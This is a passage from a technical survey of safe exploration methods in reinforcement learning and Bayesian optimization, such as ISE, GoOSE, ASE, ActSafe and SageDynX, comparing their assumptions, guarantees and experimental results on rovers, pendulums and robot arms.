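which is the width of its confidence interval. This is easy to compute, but it is only an indirect measure of usefulness. It reflects how little the agent knows about s, not how much a reading there would reveal about the uncertified states beyond. It also takes no account of how noisy the reading will be.

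### Information about what lies outside

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measure usefulness directly. Let p be the probability, according to the Gaussian process, that a state z is unsafe. The agent's uncertainty about whether z is safe is the entropy

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 when the agent is sure and about 0.69 when the odds are even. The value of a reading at a permitted state s is the amount by which the agent expects it to reduce H(z), averaged over the readings it might get. The rule, called information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), finds the pair of s and z with the largest expected reduction and measures s.

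In the earlier row of one-meter squares, after the first reading of 1.0, the square two meters from the seed square has an 8% chance of being unsafe, so its entropy is about 0.29. By the paper's approximate formula, a second reading on the seed square would reduce this entropy by only 0.0004, because the agent already knows that square well. A reading one meter away would reduce it by about 0.17, more than half.

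The widest-interval rule would lead to the same choice here, but the two rules can differ when some places are noisier than others. Suppose the agent can step one meter left or right, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the right and 1.0 on the left. The intervals are equally wide, so the widest-interval rule ranks the two steps equally. But a reading on the right is still worth 0.17, compared with only 0.03 on the left.

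Bottero and colleagues tested this on functions of four and six variables with two equally high peaks, one in a low-noise half of the space and one in a high-noise half. Methods like SafeOpt sampled both halves about equally often and stayed closer to the start, while ISE certified regions further out as safe, where the values were higher. On 50 random functions with equal noise everywhere, a version of ISE that also searches for the best option did about as well as SafeOpt. ISE is therefore most attractive where noise varies, or where nobody knows a good Lipschitz constant, since it doesn't need one.

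On a finite set of options, ISE is also proven to eventually certify everything it safely could, up to the accuracy ε. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because the agent has to search over pairs of states, which doubles the number of dimensions. In large spaces, Bottero and colleagues therefore restrict each search to a randomly chosen line.

### Counting possible outcomes

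In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019), the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. It knows only that each action always has the same result in the same state, and that similar actions in similar states have similar results. So each move it observes rules out some outcomes of other moves. If a robot jumps from one place and lands at x, the same jump from a place at distance d must land inside a circle of radius L · d around x. Each jump the robot observes gives another circle, and an untried jump must land where all the circles overlap. The robot may try the jump once it is sure it can return to the seed set from every remaining outcome.

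For each action a in each state s, the agent calculates Δ(s, a), the number of possible outcomes that it expects to rule out by trying the action, added up over all state-action pairs. It then maximizes

Δ(s, a) / (steps needed to reach s + 1)

For example, a test that would rule out 30 outcomes but is five steps away scores 5. A test that would rule out only 12 but is one step away scores 6, so the agent does that one first. The widest-interval rule and ISE ignore distance.

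An agent that directly maximizes the immediate growth of its safe set can get stuck in one part of the state space. Bıyık and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated robot hopping along a line of hilly ground. Beyond 6.6 units from the center on either side, the slopes were too steep for it to return. The robot expanded its safe set quickly at first and reached −6.2 on one side. It was still near that limit after 2,000 actions, although its safe set extended only to 1.7 on the other side. It took any nearby chance to expand and otherwise headed for the nearest boundary, so it never crossed to the other side.

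The robot that counted outcomes expanded its safe set further, because its choices also took into account what it could learn away from the boundary. Even this robot did not certify the whole safe range within 600 actions, and the paper's theorems cover safety but not complete exploration. The tests were also one-dimensional, and the boundary the agent has to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

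### Measuring only what a goal requires

An agent with a destination may need only one safe route. On an open grid, a direct route to a target 50 moves away enters 50 squares, but about 5,100 squares lie within 50 moves of the start. Certifying all of them as safe would be wasteful if the agent never leaves the route.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, designed an algorithm called GoOSE for this case. It is an add-on to an ordinary learning algorithm that has no safety rule of its own. GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The *pessimistic set* is the permitted set, calculated from the lower confidence bounds. The *optimistic set* comes from a similar calculation with the upper bounds minus ε, and contains the states that could still turn out to be safe and returnable. The algorithm works as follows:

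1. The ordinary learner proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states in the optimistic set by how useful they would be for reaching the target. It can, for example, use the estimated cost of the route from each state to the target.
4. It finds the highest-ranked state z that a favorable reading could certify. This requires a permitted state s with an interval wider than ε and u(s) − L · d(s, z) ≥ h. If several permitted states qualify, the agent measures the one with the widest interval.
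5. GoOSE updates both sets. If the target has entered the pessimistic set, the agent visits it. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the learner has to propose another. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 3.

Suppose the learner proposes cell 2 in the earlier row of seven cells. GoOSE measures cells 0 and 1, and the lower bound of 2.1 in cell 1 then certifies cell 2 as safe. SafeMDP would measure cells 0 to 3 before stopping. But if the learner proposes cell 6, GoOSE also has to measure all four of those cells before it can rule out cell 6.

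In the worst case, therefore, GoOSE needs as many measurements as full exploration, and its theorem gives a limit of the same form as SafeMDP's. The guarantee holds for any ranking in step 3. If every state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses measurements by the same rule as SafeMDP.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 random grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 squares. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a first safe path to the goal. They then used terrain from 16 places on Mars, with four start and goal pairs in each. The comparison also included SEO, an algorithm from 2018 that tries to limit travel but may fail to find a path even if one exists. The table gives averages over the 64 Mars scenarios, as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

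| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements but required about 18 times as much travel as SEO. A rover that can measure easily but drives slowly might do better with SEO, or with a version of GoOSE that ranks distant states lower.

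These experiments also partly answered the reviewer who asked how to tune SafeMDP for unknown terrain. Turchetta and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to 1,000 noisy height readings from each map. On a real mission, such readings could come from satellite images. But as in 2016, the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

### When exploring more is worthwhile

A rover that has mapped only the route to one rock may have to start exploring again when its operators choose a different rock. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the agent gets a new goal in every episode. It switches between a safety policy it learned beforehand and a goal-reaching policy it is still learning.

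GoOSE keeps its old measurements, which weakens this objection. Its theorem limits the total number of measurements over all targets, so even a long series of goals cannot push that total above the worst case for full exploration. Exploring everything first does let the agent respond at once to a new goal, which matters if it has spare time now but will have little time later.

A more serious objection is that the best solution may lie in a region the agent has not certified. An optimizer that looks only inside the certified set may never expand it if the options near the edge are poor, as the simpler rule in the SafeOpt experiments showed. Bottero and colleagues found that an optimizer of this kind did about as well as SafeOpt when performance and safety were the same function, because the edge of the certified set was often a promising place to look. It did very badly when they were two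 independent functions.

GoOSE reduces this risk by letting the learner propose targets outside the certified set. Prajapat and colleagues make this idea explicit in their 2024 algorithm for agents that are given their objective but not which places are safe. The agent compares the best place to stop in the pessimistic set with the best one in the optimistic set. If the pessimistic one is at least as good, the agent goes there and stops, because no place it could still certify would be better by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, it measures as close to the optimistic one as it safely can.

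### Expanding first and optimizing later

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first expands the safe set, always measuring the expander with the widest interval, and then searches the set for the best option. SafeOpt mixes the two tasks by comparing interval widths, which makes little sense if safety is a temperature and performance is a gripping force. StageOpt's separate stages avoid that comparison. They also let the agent use a different kind of measurement in each stage, such as asking a patient only about comfort in the first.

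In simulations, Sui and colleagues ended StageOpt's first stage when the safe set had not grown for 10 measurements, or after 80 of the 100 available measurements. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. Sui and colleagues also used a preference-based version of StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over 10 weeks. It never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices were better than the physicians' best. The physicians became confident that the safe set was complete after 300 to 400 trials, more than half of the total. The study had only one patient and tested no rival algorithm, so it is hard to say whether a more selective method would have been faster.

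An agent that only tries to expand the safe set can take most of its measurements on the border. If the state just beyond a border state is slightly unsafe, the border state can remain an expander, and the agent may keep measuring it until its interval is as narrow as ε. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and an interval extending two standard errors either side, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 takes 16 readings, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes 1,600. The agent may have to repeat this along the whole border, even if the best option is well inside the safe set.

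Turchetta and colleagues found this effect when they compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions. GoOSE found good options faster, especially in two dimensions, where more points on the border are irrelevant to the optimum. ISE alone can also spend measurements on irrelevant points, so Bottero and colleagues combine it with a rule for choosing measurements that are informative about the best option in the safe set. The agent takes the measurement that gives the most information about either safety or the best option at each step. They prove that this combination also finds the safe optimum, but note that it works best when safety and performance have similar scales.

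An agent that explores without regard to the task can also perform the task badly while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes this criticism of ActSafe, a method for unknown dynamics that explores without using the reward.

### Reaching a goal when actions can misfire

GoOSE assumes that every action has one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to a robot that may skid, provided that the probability of each result is known. It keeps GoOSE's method of choosing measurements but changes the conditions for entering a state.

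A state now counts as returnable only if the robot has an action there with some chance of bringing it closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the returnable states. On a finite map, a robot that follows such actions will eventually get back with probability 1, however often it skids. The robot must also approach new states safely, so if driving north could take it northeast or northwest instead, all three squares must be returnable before it tries.

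The first test used eight simulated maps, divided into small squares, with hazards such as craters. The robot moved in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.35 and otherwise slid to one of the two neighboring diagonals. Later tests used continuous positions with random errors, and a simulated robot arm that had to push past objects without tipping them too far. The objects looked identical but weighed between 0.25 and 5 kg. The baseline was GoOSE, modified to check the next intended position before each move and replan if it looked unsafe.

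| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | GoOSE baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous positions, 425 runs | GoOSE baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Objects, 55 runs | GoOSE baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
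| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid result is strong, although 80 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7%. It shows the danger of ignoring skidding, but not how the method compares with others that account for chance, because the baseline was designed for actions that always work as intended.

With continuous positions, the method no longer guarantees that the robot can return. About 23% of the runs with the standard version neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. The relaxed version narrows the confidence intervals by 1% whenever it has no target left, down to 1.45 standard deviations either side of the mean. This let far more robots reach the goal but also caused more violations of the limit. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings.

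They also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to move a spatula across a table past chip cans weighted with rocks and packing foam. In both arrangements they tested, the arm reached the other side without tipping any can too far. An arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

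## Exploring when the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the result of every action is known. Safe Stochastic Explorer allows for random results, such as skidding, but requires their probabilities. The designers of a racing car can specify where the edges of the track are, but they may not know how far the car will slide when it brakes on a damp surface.

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot plan a sure route to a measurement or back, because its actions may take it somewhere else. Small errors also build up along the way. Suppose the agent's model misjudges each step by up to 1 cm, and the system stretches any gap between the planned and real positions by 10% per step. The agent may be 16 cm from its planned position after 10 steps, and more than 11 meters from it after 50. If the system instead shrinks gaps by 10% per step, the error never exceeds 10 cm.

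The agent can easily collect data about the dynamics, because at each step it observes where one action led from one state. It is harder to keep moving through unfamiliar states without entering one from which it can't return.

### Regions from which the system returns to rest

In control engineering, a *region of attraction* is a set of states from which a system under a given policy eventually settles at a resting point without ever leaving the set. For example, a marble anywhere inside a bowl rolls back to the bottom. An invariant region requires only that the system stay inside it, so the system may never settle.

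*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent can enlarge a region of attraction while it learns the dynamics. The method uses a *Lyapunov function* v(s), which is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. If the policy makes v fall at every step from every state where v(s) is at most some level c, those states form a region of attraction, because v keeps falling towards its minimum at the resting point.

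The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it checks the worst case. Let u(s, a) be the upper confidence bound on the value of v after action a in state s. The policy passes the test in state s if its action there satisfies

u(s, a) < v(s)

The computer runs this test on a grid and adds a margin, based on Lipschitz constants, to cover the states between the grid points.

For example, let the state be a single number s, with v(s) = s². At s = 1, the agent has enough data to bound the next state between 0.4 and 0.8. So v falls from 1 to at most 0.64, and the state passes. At s = 2, the agent has less data, and the next state could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.3. Since v might rise from 4 to 5.29, the region cannot extend that far yet. More readings near s = 1 would also narrow the interval at s = 2, and once its upper end is below 2, that state passes too.

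An exploratory action does not have to make v fall. It only has to leave the system inside the region, where the policy can take over again. If the region has level c = 1, the agent may try a push at s = 0.5 that could take it to 0.9, since 0.9² is still below 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy that passes the test on the largest region, and record its level c.
2. List all pairs of state and action in the region for which u(s, a) is at most c.
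3. Try the pair with the widest confidence interval, and update the model.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the designer supplies v and the Lipschitz constants, and that some initial policy is safe near the resting point. The unknown part of the dynamics must also satisfy a norm bound like the one for SafeMDP. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the true region of attraction, and exploration is complete after finitely many measurements, in much the same sense as for SafeMDP but with state-action pairs in place of states.

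But the proof assumes that the agent can reach whichever pair it picks in step 3, which is difficult when the dynamics are unknown. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so it does not suit an agent that learns by acting in the real world. Step 1 is also too hard to compute exactly, so Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote a practical version that improves the policy approximately and then finds its region. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of complete exploration.

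They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it leans too far. The agent started with a model that had too low a mass and no friction. Its initial policy, designed for that model, worked only near the upright position. It then trained a small neural network as its new policy. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The new policy also controlled the pendulum far better than the initial one.

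As in the Mars experiment, the theorem does not quite cover the version Berkenkamp and colleagues ran, because they fixed the confidence multiplier at 2. This makes each state safe with high probability, but not all of them together. The grid is a more serious obstacle to larger systems. With 100 cells per dimension, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 cells, while a drone with a six-dimensional state would need a trillion. They note that the computation does not have to run in real time, since the agent can keep using an old certified policy indefinitely.

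### Learning about one state from another

Roderick and colleagues designed their 2020 algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), for environments where the same action in the same state can have different results. It works in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but it does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to learn which actions lead to danger later.

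Their example is Philippe Petit, who walked between two skyscrapers in 1974. A walker would sensibly practice first on a rope a few feet off the ground. The two ropes may be far apart, but the same step moves the walker in the same way on both. A Lipschitz bound based on distance could not express this similarity.

In ASE, the designer specifies how similar two state-action pairs are with two functions. The first matches the outcomes of one pair to those of the other, so that "one foot further along the practice rope" corresponds to "one foot further along the high rope". The second gives an upper limit, Δ, on the sum of the absolute differences in probability between matched outcomes. Δ is zero for identical ropes and slightly above zero if there is slightly more wind higher up.

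Before the agent takes an action, it must know every state that the action could lead to. No amount of data could establish this if outcomes could be arbitrarily rare, so ASE assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, a known value. If τ = 0.05, a possible outcome has at most about a 1% chance of not appearing in 90 tries, so the agent can rule out an outcome it hasn't seen in those tries with little risk of error. It can also rule out outcomes of an untried action using data from an analogous action, if Δ is small compared with τ.

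ASE certifies an action only if the agent can then return to the seed set with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action. The walker on the practice rope must therefore also learn to turn around and walk back. Like GoOSE, ASE explores only as much as the task requires. It finds the route that would be best under the most favorable model that fits the data. If the whole route is certified, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent practices actions analogous to the uncertified actions on or near the route.

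The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and does more than ε worse than the best safe policy in only a limited number of steps. This limit is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/τ and the time needed to travel between certified states, but it is still enormous. Up to a constant, the proof requires at least S · H⁴ records of each state-action pair, where S is the number of states and H is a planning horizon that grows with the travel time. For 100 states and a horizon of 100, that is 10 billion records per pair. Roderick and colleagues say that they did not try to find a tight limit.

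ASE was tested in a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares and in a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each agent entered.

| Agent | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, an optimistic explorer | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |

The other three agents have no safety rule, so there is no reason to expect them to be safe. The more informative comparison is between ASE and versions of R-max and the random explorer that Roderick and colleagues restricted to certified actions. These versions were also safe, but took many more poor actions than ASE before they learned the task.

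ASE depends heavily on its analogies. The proof requires that any safe action at the edge of the certified set has a return path whose every step resembles something already in the set. Roderick and colleagues accept that this may seem stringent, but argue that without it, the agent could get stuck with a small certified set and act poorly forever. The guarantee also fails if the designer matches the wrong states, for example by overlooking ice on the high rope.

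### Certifying whole policies

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, certifies whole policies because checking every state-action pair is impractical for a robot that steers by camera. The agent predicts what would happen if it followed a policy from the start of an episode to the end, under every model that still fits its data. After each episode, it goes back to the start.

The designer supplies a cost for each state and action, such as 1 for each collision, and a budget. A policy is safe if its *expected* total cost over an episode stays within the budget, which is weaker than a ban on every unsafe state. The agent also needs a few policies known to be safe as its seed set, perhaps from a simulator or from human demonstrations.

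ActSafe uses a pessimistic estimate of a policy's safety cost, the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the data. Suppose three models fit the data and predict costs of 2, 5 and 9 for a policy. With a budget of 8, the agent may not use this policy, even though the average prediction is only 5.3. If new data rule out the third model, the agent may use the policy.

Among the policies it may use, the agent optimistically picks the one whose path has the highest total uncertainty under any of the remaining models. After a fixed number of such episodes, it switches to maximizing the reward. Like the expanders in SafeOpt, the separate exploration phase is meant to keep the agent from getting stuck in a small safe set, which can happen if it only pursues reward.

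If the dynamics meet the usual norm and Lipschitz conditions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, the agent finds a policy within ε of the best reachable one after a finite number of episodes. The condition for that number has the sixth power of the episode length on its right-hand side, so doubling the length multiplies that side by 64.

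With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole for ten episodes each and incurred no penalties for unsafe behavior. A version that planned with the model's average prediction did incur penalties. But ActSafe ended up with a lower reward than the less cautious methods.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network cannot be used to identify safe policies, so each agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, during which violations did not count. Afterward, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. The theorem does not cover these tests, and a real robot would need close supervision during those first 200,000 steps.

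Like the method of Vignola and colleagues, ActSafe also needs someone to put the system back at the start after every episode.

### Why a failed plan is still informative

A drone that learns during a long flight cannot start again every few seconds. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, September 2025) proves a guarantee for this case. The agent learns from a single run, without resets. It knows its constraints, such as the edges of a track, and must satisfy them at every step.

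The agent starts in a known safe set, which for a drone might be the states close to hovering. The set must be an invariant region, and the agent must be able to steer from any state in it to any other. Every plan covers a fixed number of steps and ends in this set. The proof uses two sets of policies:

- The *pessimistic policy set* contains a policy if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set under every model that still fits the data, whatever the noise does.
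- The *optimistic policy set* contains a policy if it does this under at least one of those models, with a margin of ε.

If the true model is among those that fit the data, every policy in the pessimistic set is truly safe. Every policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε is in the optimistic set. As the agent learns, it rules out models, so the pessimistic set can grow and the optimistic set shrinks.

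To explore, the agent looks for a pessimistic policy that would take it through a highly uncertain state according to at least one remaining model. That model may be wrong, so the agent may never reach the state, but it will learn something either way. If the real trajectory stays close to the plan, the agent passes near the uncertain state and learns about the dynamics there. If the trajectory drifts away, the model must have made a large error somewhere along the way. Such an error is possible only where the agent was uncertain, so the agent has gained informative data there.

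The proof turns this into a contradiction. Let w be the width of the confidence interval for the dynamics, and call a reading informative if w was at least w₀ where the agent took it. Suppose none of the readings on a trip were informative. Then the model was nearly right at every step, and the agent stayed within a distance G · (w₀ + η) of its planned trajectory, where η is the largest possible noise. The factor G allows for errors that build up:

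G = 1 + (L + K) + (L + K)² + …

There is one term for each step of the plan. L limits how quickly the dynamics change from state to state, and K does the same for w. So when the plan called for the agent to be in the uncertain state, w at its real position was at most K · G · (w₀ + η) lower than in the plan. The agent therefore considers only plans that pass through a state where w is at least

W = w₀ + K · G · (w₀ + η)

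With this threshold, w at the agent's real position was still at least w₀, so that reading was informative after all.

W can grow quickly with the length of the plan. With L = 1, K = 0.1, w₀ = 0.01 and no noise, W is 0.026 for a plan of 10 steps and 1.17 for a plan of 50, so with the longer plan the agent could stop exploring while it was still very uncertain in some places. If the system pulls trajectories together, with L = 0.8, W stays below 0.02 however long the plan is. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the plan when L is above 1.

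The paper compares its rule with an earlier control method that accepts a plan only if the plan would be informative even in the worst case. The more uncertain the agent is, the less information that method can guarantee, which is a disadvantage at the start, when the agent knows least.

### The finite-time result and its noise limit

Each trip gives at least one informative reading, so exploration must end for the same reason as with SafeMDP. The limit on the number of trips again depends on the information capacity and on 1/w₀². With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent satisfies its constraints at every step and finishes within this limit. By then it has certified every policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε, if a continuous series of safe policies connects that policy to one the agent had already certified. The agent may need a few extra steps to reach the right starting point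 in the safe set.

ε cannot be smaller than an amount proportional to the noise, and the factor can be large. In the 10-step example, with everything measured in meters and noise of at most 1 cm, the formula in the proof requires a margin of more than 1.25 meters, even if w₀ is almost zero. For a car on a narrow track, the theorem would guarantee very little, because the best line often runs close to the edge. This is a worst-case calculation, and a real car might learn to drive much closer to the edge than that.

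Prajapat and colleagues designed a second algorithm, SageDynX, for an agent with a task. It decides when to stop exploring much as their 2024 algorithm does, but it compares the rewards of the best pessimistic and optimistic policies rather than comparing places to stop. Until then, it looks for informative readings that help with the task, and it replans as soon as it gets one, without first returning to the safe set. To allow this, the proof assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set accurately.

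In simulations, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car had to follow a reference line around a track. SageDynX had about a tenth or less of the regret of two other agents, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 steps in the drone task and 1,000 in the car task before pursuing the reward. Regret was measured against an agent that knew the true dynamics, and each result is an average over 10 runs. Computing one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

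The agent that explored first works much like ActSafe without resets, so the result supports exploring with the task in mind. The result is not a direct test of the worst-case theory, because the software checks a finite sample of possible models and considers only simple policies. The safety guarantee has no time limit, but the guarantee of near-optimal reward covers only the fixed number of steps in a plan.

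### A zone and a model that improve together

Better knowledge of the dynamics lets an agent certify more actions as safe, and trying those actions improves its knowledge further. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends and presents a method called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE).

Here a model lists the next states that each action might lead to, and the list must include the true next state. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs whose states all satisfy the constraints. Every next state listed for each pair must also be in the zone, so the agent always has another acceptable action. The zone is thus an invariant region that also specifies the permitted actions for each state.

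SEE alternates between finding the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to shorten the model's lists of possible next states. Inside the zone, the agent tries every action and keeps only the next state it observes, since the same action in the same state always has the same result. Outside the zone, SEE rules out any next state that no model with Lipschitz constant L could produce, given the data.

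For example, suppose the states are whole numbers and those above 6 are unsafe. One action in the zone leads to state 4. Another action, at distance 1 from the first and just outside the zone, might lead to any state from 2 to 8. If L is 1.5, its result must lie within 1.5 of state 4, which leaves only 3, 4 and 5. If the agent has an acceptable action in each of these states, it adds the new action to the zone. It can then try the action and use the result to judge actions further out. If L were 3, the new action could still lead to state 7, which is unsafe, so it would stay outside the zone.

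Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Once a zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the agent rules out a possible next state for some action outside it. The agent collects data only inside the zone, so without an assumption linking that data to actions outside, the zone would never grow.

They also prove that the lists never get longer and the zone never gets smaller. If neither changes in a round, the process has reached a fixed point, which they call the *equilibrium* of safe exploration. If there are finitely many states and actions, this happens after finitely many rounds. The final zone can still be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would find, because the lists outside it may still contain dangerous states that are not really possible.

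Finding every next state that can be ruled out is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues therefore use a simpler test, which compares actions two at a time and may leave some impossible states on the lists. This keeps the method safe but can make the final zone smaller. The method is still slow because its worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so a grid with twice as many pairs may take eight times as long.

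SEE violated no constraints in three simulated tests. In a simple model of a cart with a position and a speed, it found the entire true zone in 8 rounds. It found 96% of the zone for a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the pendulum result comes from the simpler test or from a limit on what any agent could safely explore.

The cart test also shows how much depends on L. The true value of L is 1.73, and a user who did not know this would have to guess higher to be safe.

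| Assumed L | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

Overestimating L by 10% did not change the final zone, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent makes progress, without going below the true value. But progress alone does not show whether the value is still high enough. They also suggest estimating L from existing data.

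Performance also depends on the starting model. In the cart test, the initial lists were centered on the true next states, and the agent knew the exact dynamics in a region around the resting point. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of that region, the agent found only 0.4% of the true zone. With a starting model built from imperfect data, the agent might do worse than their main result suggests.

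### What each method needs and guarantees

All five methods need some assumption about how one part of the dynamics resembles another. The table lists the main requirements that differ.

| Method | Must be known in advance | Resets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov regions (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A Lyapunov function, a policy that is safe near the resting point, Lipschitz constants and a norm limit | The proof assumes that the agent can reach any chosen state in the region | The system stays in the region of attraction, and the ideal version explores completely in finite time |
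| ASE (Roderick and colleagues) | Rewards, a seed set, analogies and the lowest probability of any possible outcome | None | No dangerous action ever, and only a limited number of poor ones |
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | Rewards, costs, safe starting policies, Lipschitz constants and a norm limit | After every episode | Expected cost within budget in every episode, and a near-optimal policy in finite time |
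| SageDynX and its exploration framework (Prajapat and colleagues) | Constraints, a safe set to return to, Lipschitz constants, and limits on the norm and noise | None | Constraints satisfied at every step, and a near-optimal policy in finite time, up to a tolerance that depends on the noise |
| SEE (Yang and colleagues) | Constraints, lists that include every true next state, and a Lipschitz constant | The agent can start a run in any state | Constraints satisfied at every step, and a fixed point that may fall short of the true zone |

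The guarantees for the first four methods hold with probability at least 1 − δ. SEE has no δ, because it treats its starting lists as certain. If those lists come from a statistical model, its guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

ASE and SageDynX don't need resets, but they assume instead that the agent can move freely within a region it already knows to be safe. A Mars rover could meet that condition on flat ground, so these two methods suit it best. ASE would be the better choice if the rover's slips are random and its designers can divide the terrain into a manageable number of states. SageDynX would suit continuous driving better, as long as the slips are small and have a known limit.

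## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning defines safety as ActSafe does, by a budget for the expected total cost of an episode. The underlying model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), an MDP in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider K episodes of H steps each, where every step costs between 0 and 1. The agent wants the highest expected reward among policies that satisfy

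E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ b

where c₁ to c_H are the costs at each step and b is the budget. E averages over chance events in the environment and any random choices the policy makes. A bad state is therefore acceptable if the agent enters it rarely enough.

### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. The average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Rarer harm can be even more severe. *BCPPO* (2026) considers a policy that does harm in only 5% of episodes. With a budget of 25, each of those episodes could cost 500 without the average exceeding the budget.

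Tetteh and Fleming also measured the size of this effect for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. This average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. Only one algorithm met it, on one task. Its average cost there was 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. These results don't test the theorems below, which are about other algorithms, but they do show that average cost is a poor guide to the cost of the worst episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized costs more heavily on a navigation task, the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within the budget. On some simulated running tasks, they could control the worst episodes without losing much reward.

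### Three ways to count violations

An episode's violation is the expected cost of its policy minus the budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe three safety standards. The weakest adds up the violations across episodes, so episodes under budget can cancel out episodes over budget. A stricter one adds up only the amounts over budget. The strictest requires the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode.

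The table compares three agents over 1,000 episodes with a budget of 10.

| Expected cost per episode | Sum with cancelling | Sum of excesses only | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 in turn | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 15 for 100 episodes, then 10 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 8 throughout | −2,000 | 0 | 0 |

If safe episodes can cancel out violations, the first agent looks better than the second, even though the first never stops breaking the limit. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) object to cancelling in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* because avoiding a collision today does not undo a crash that happened yesterday.

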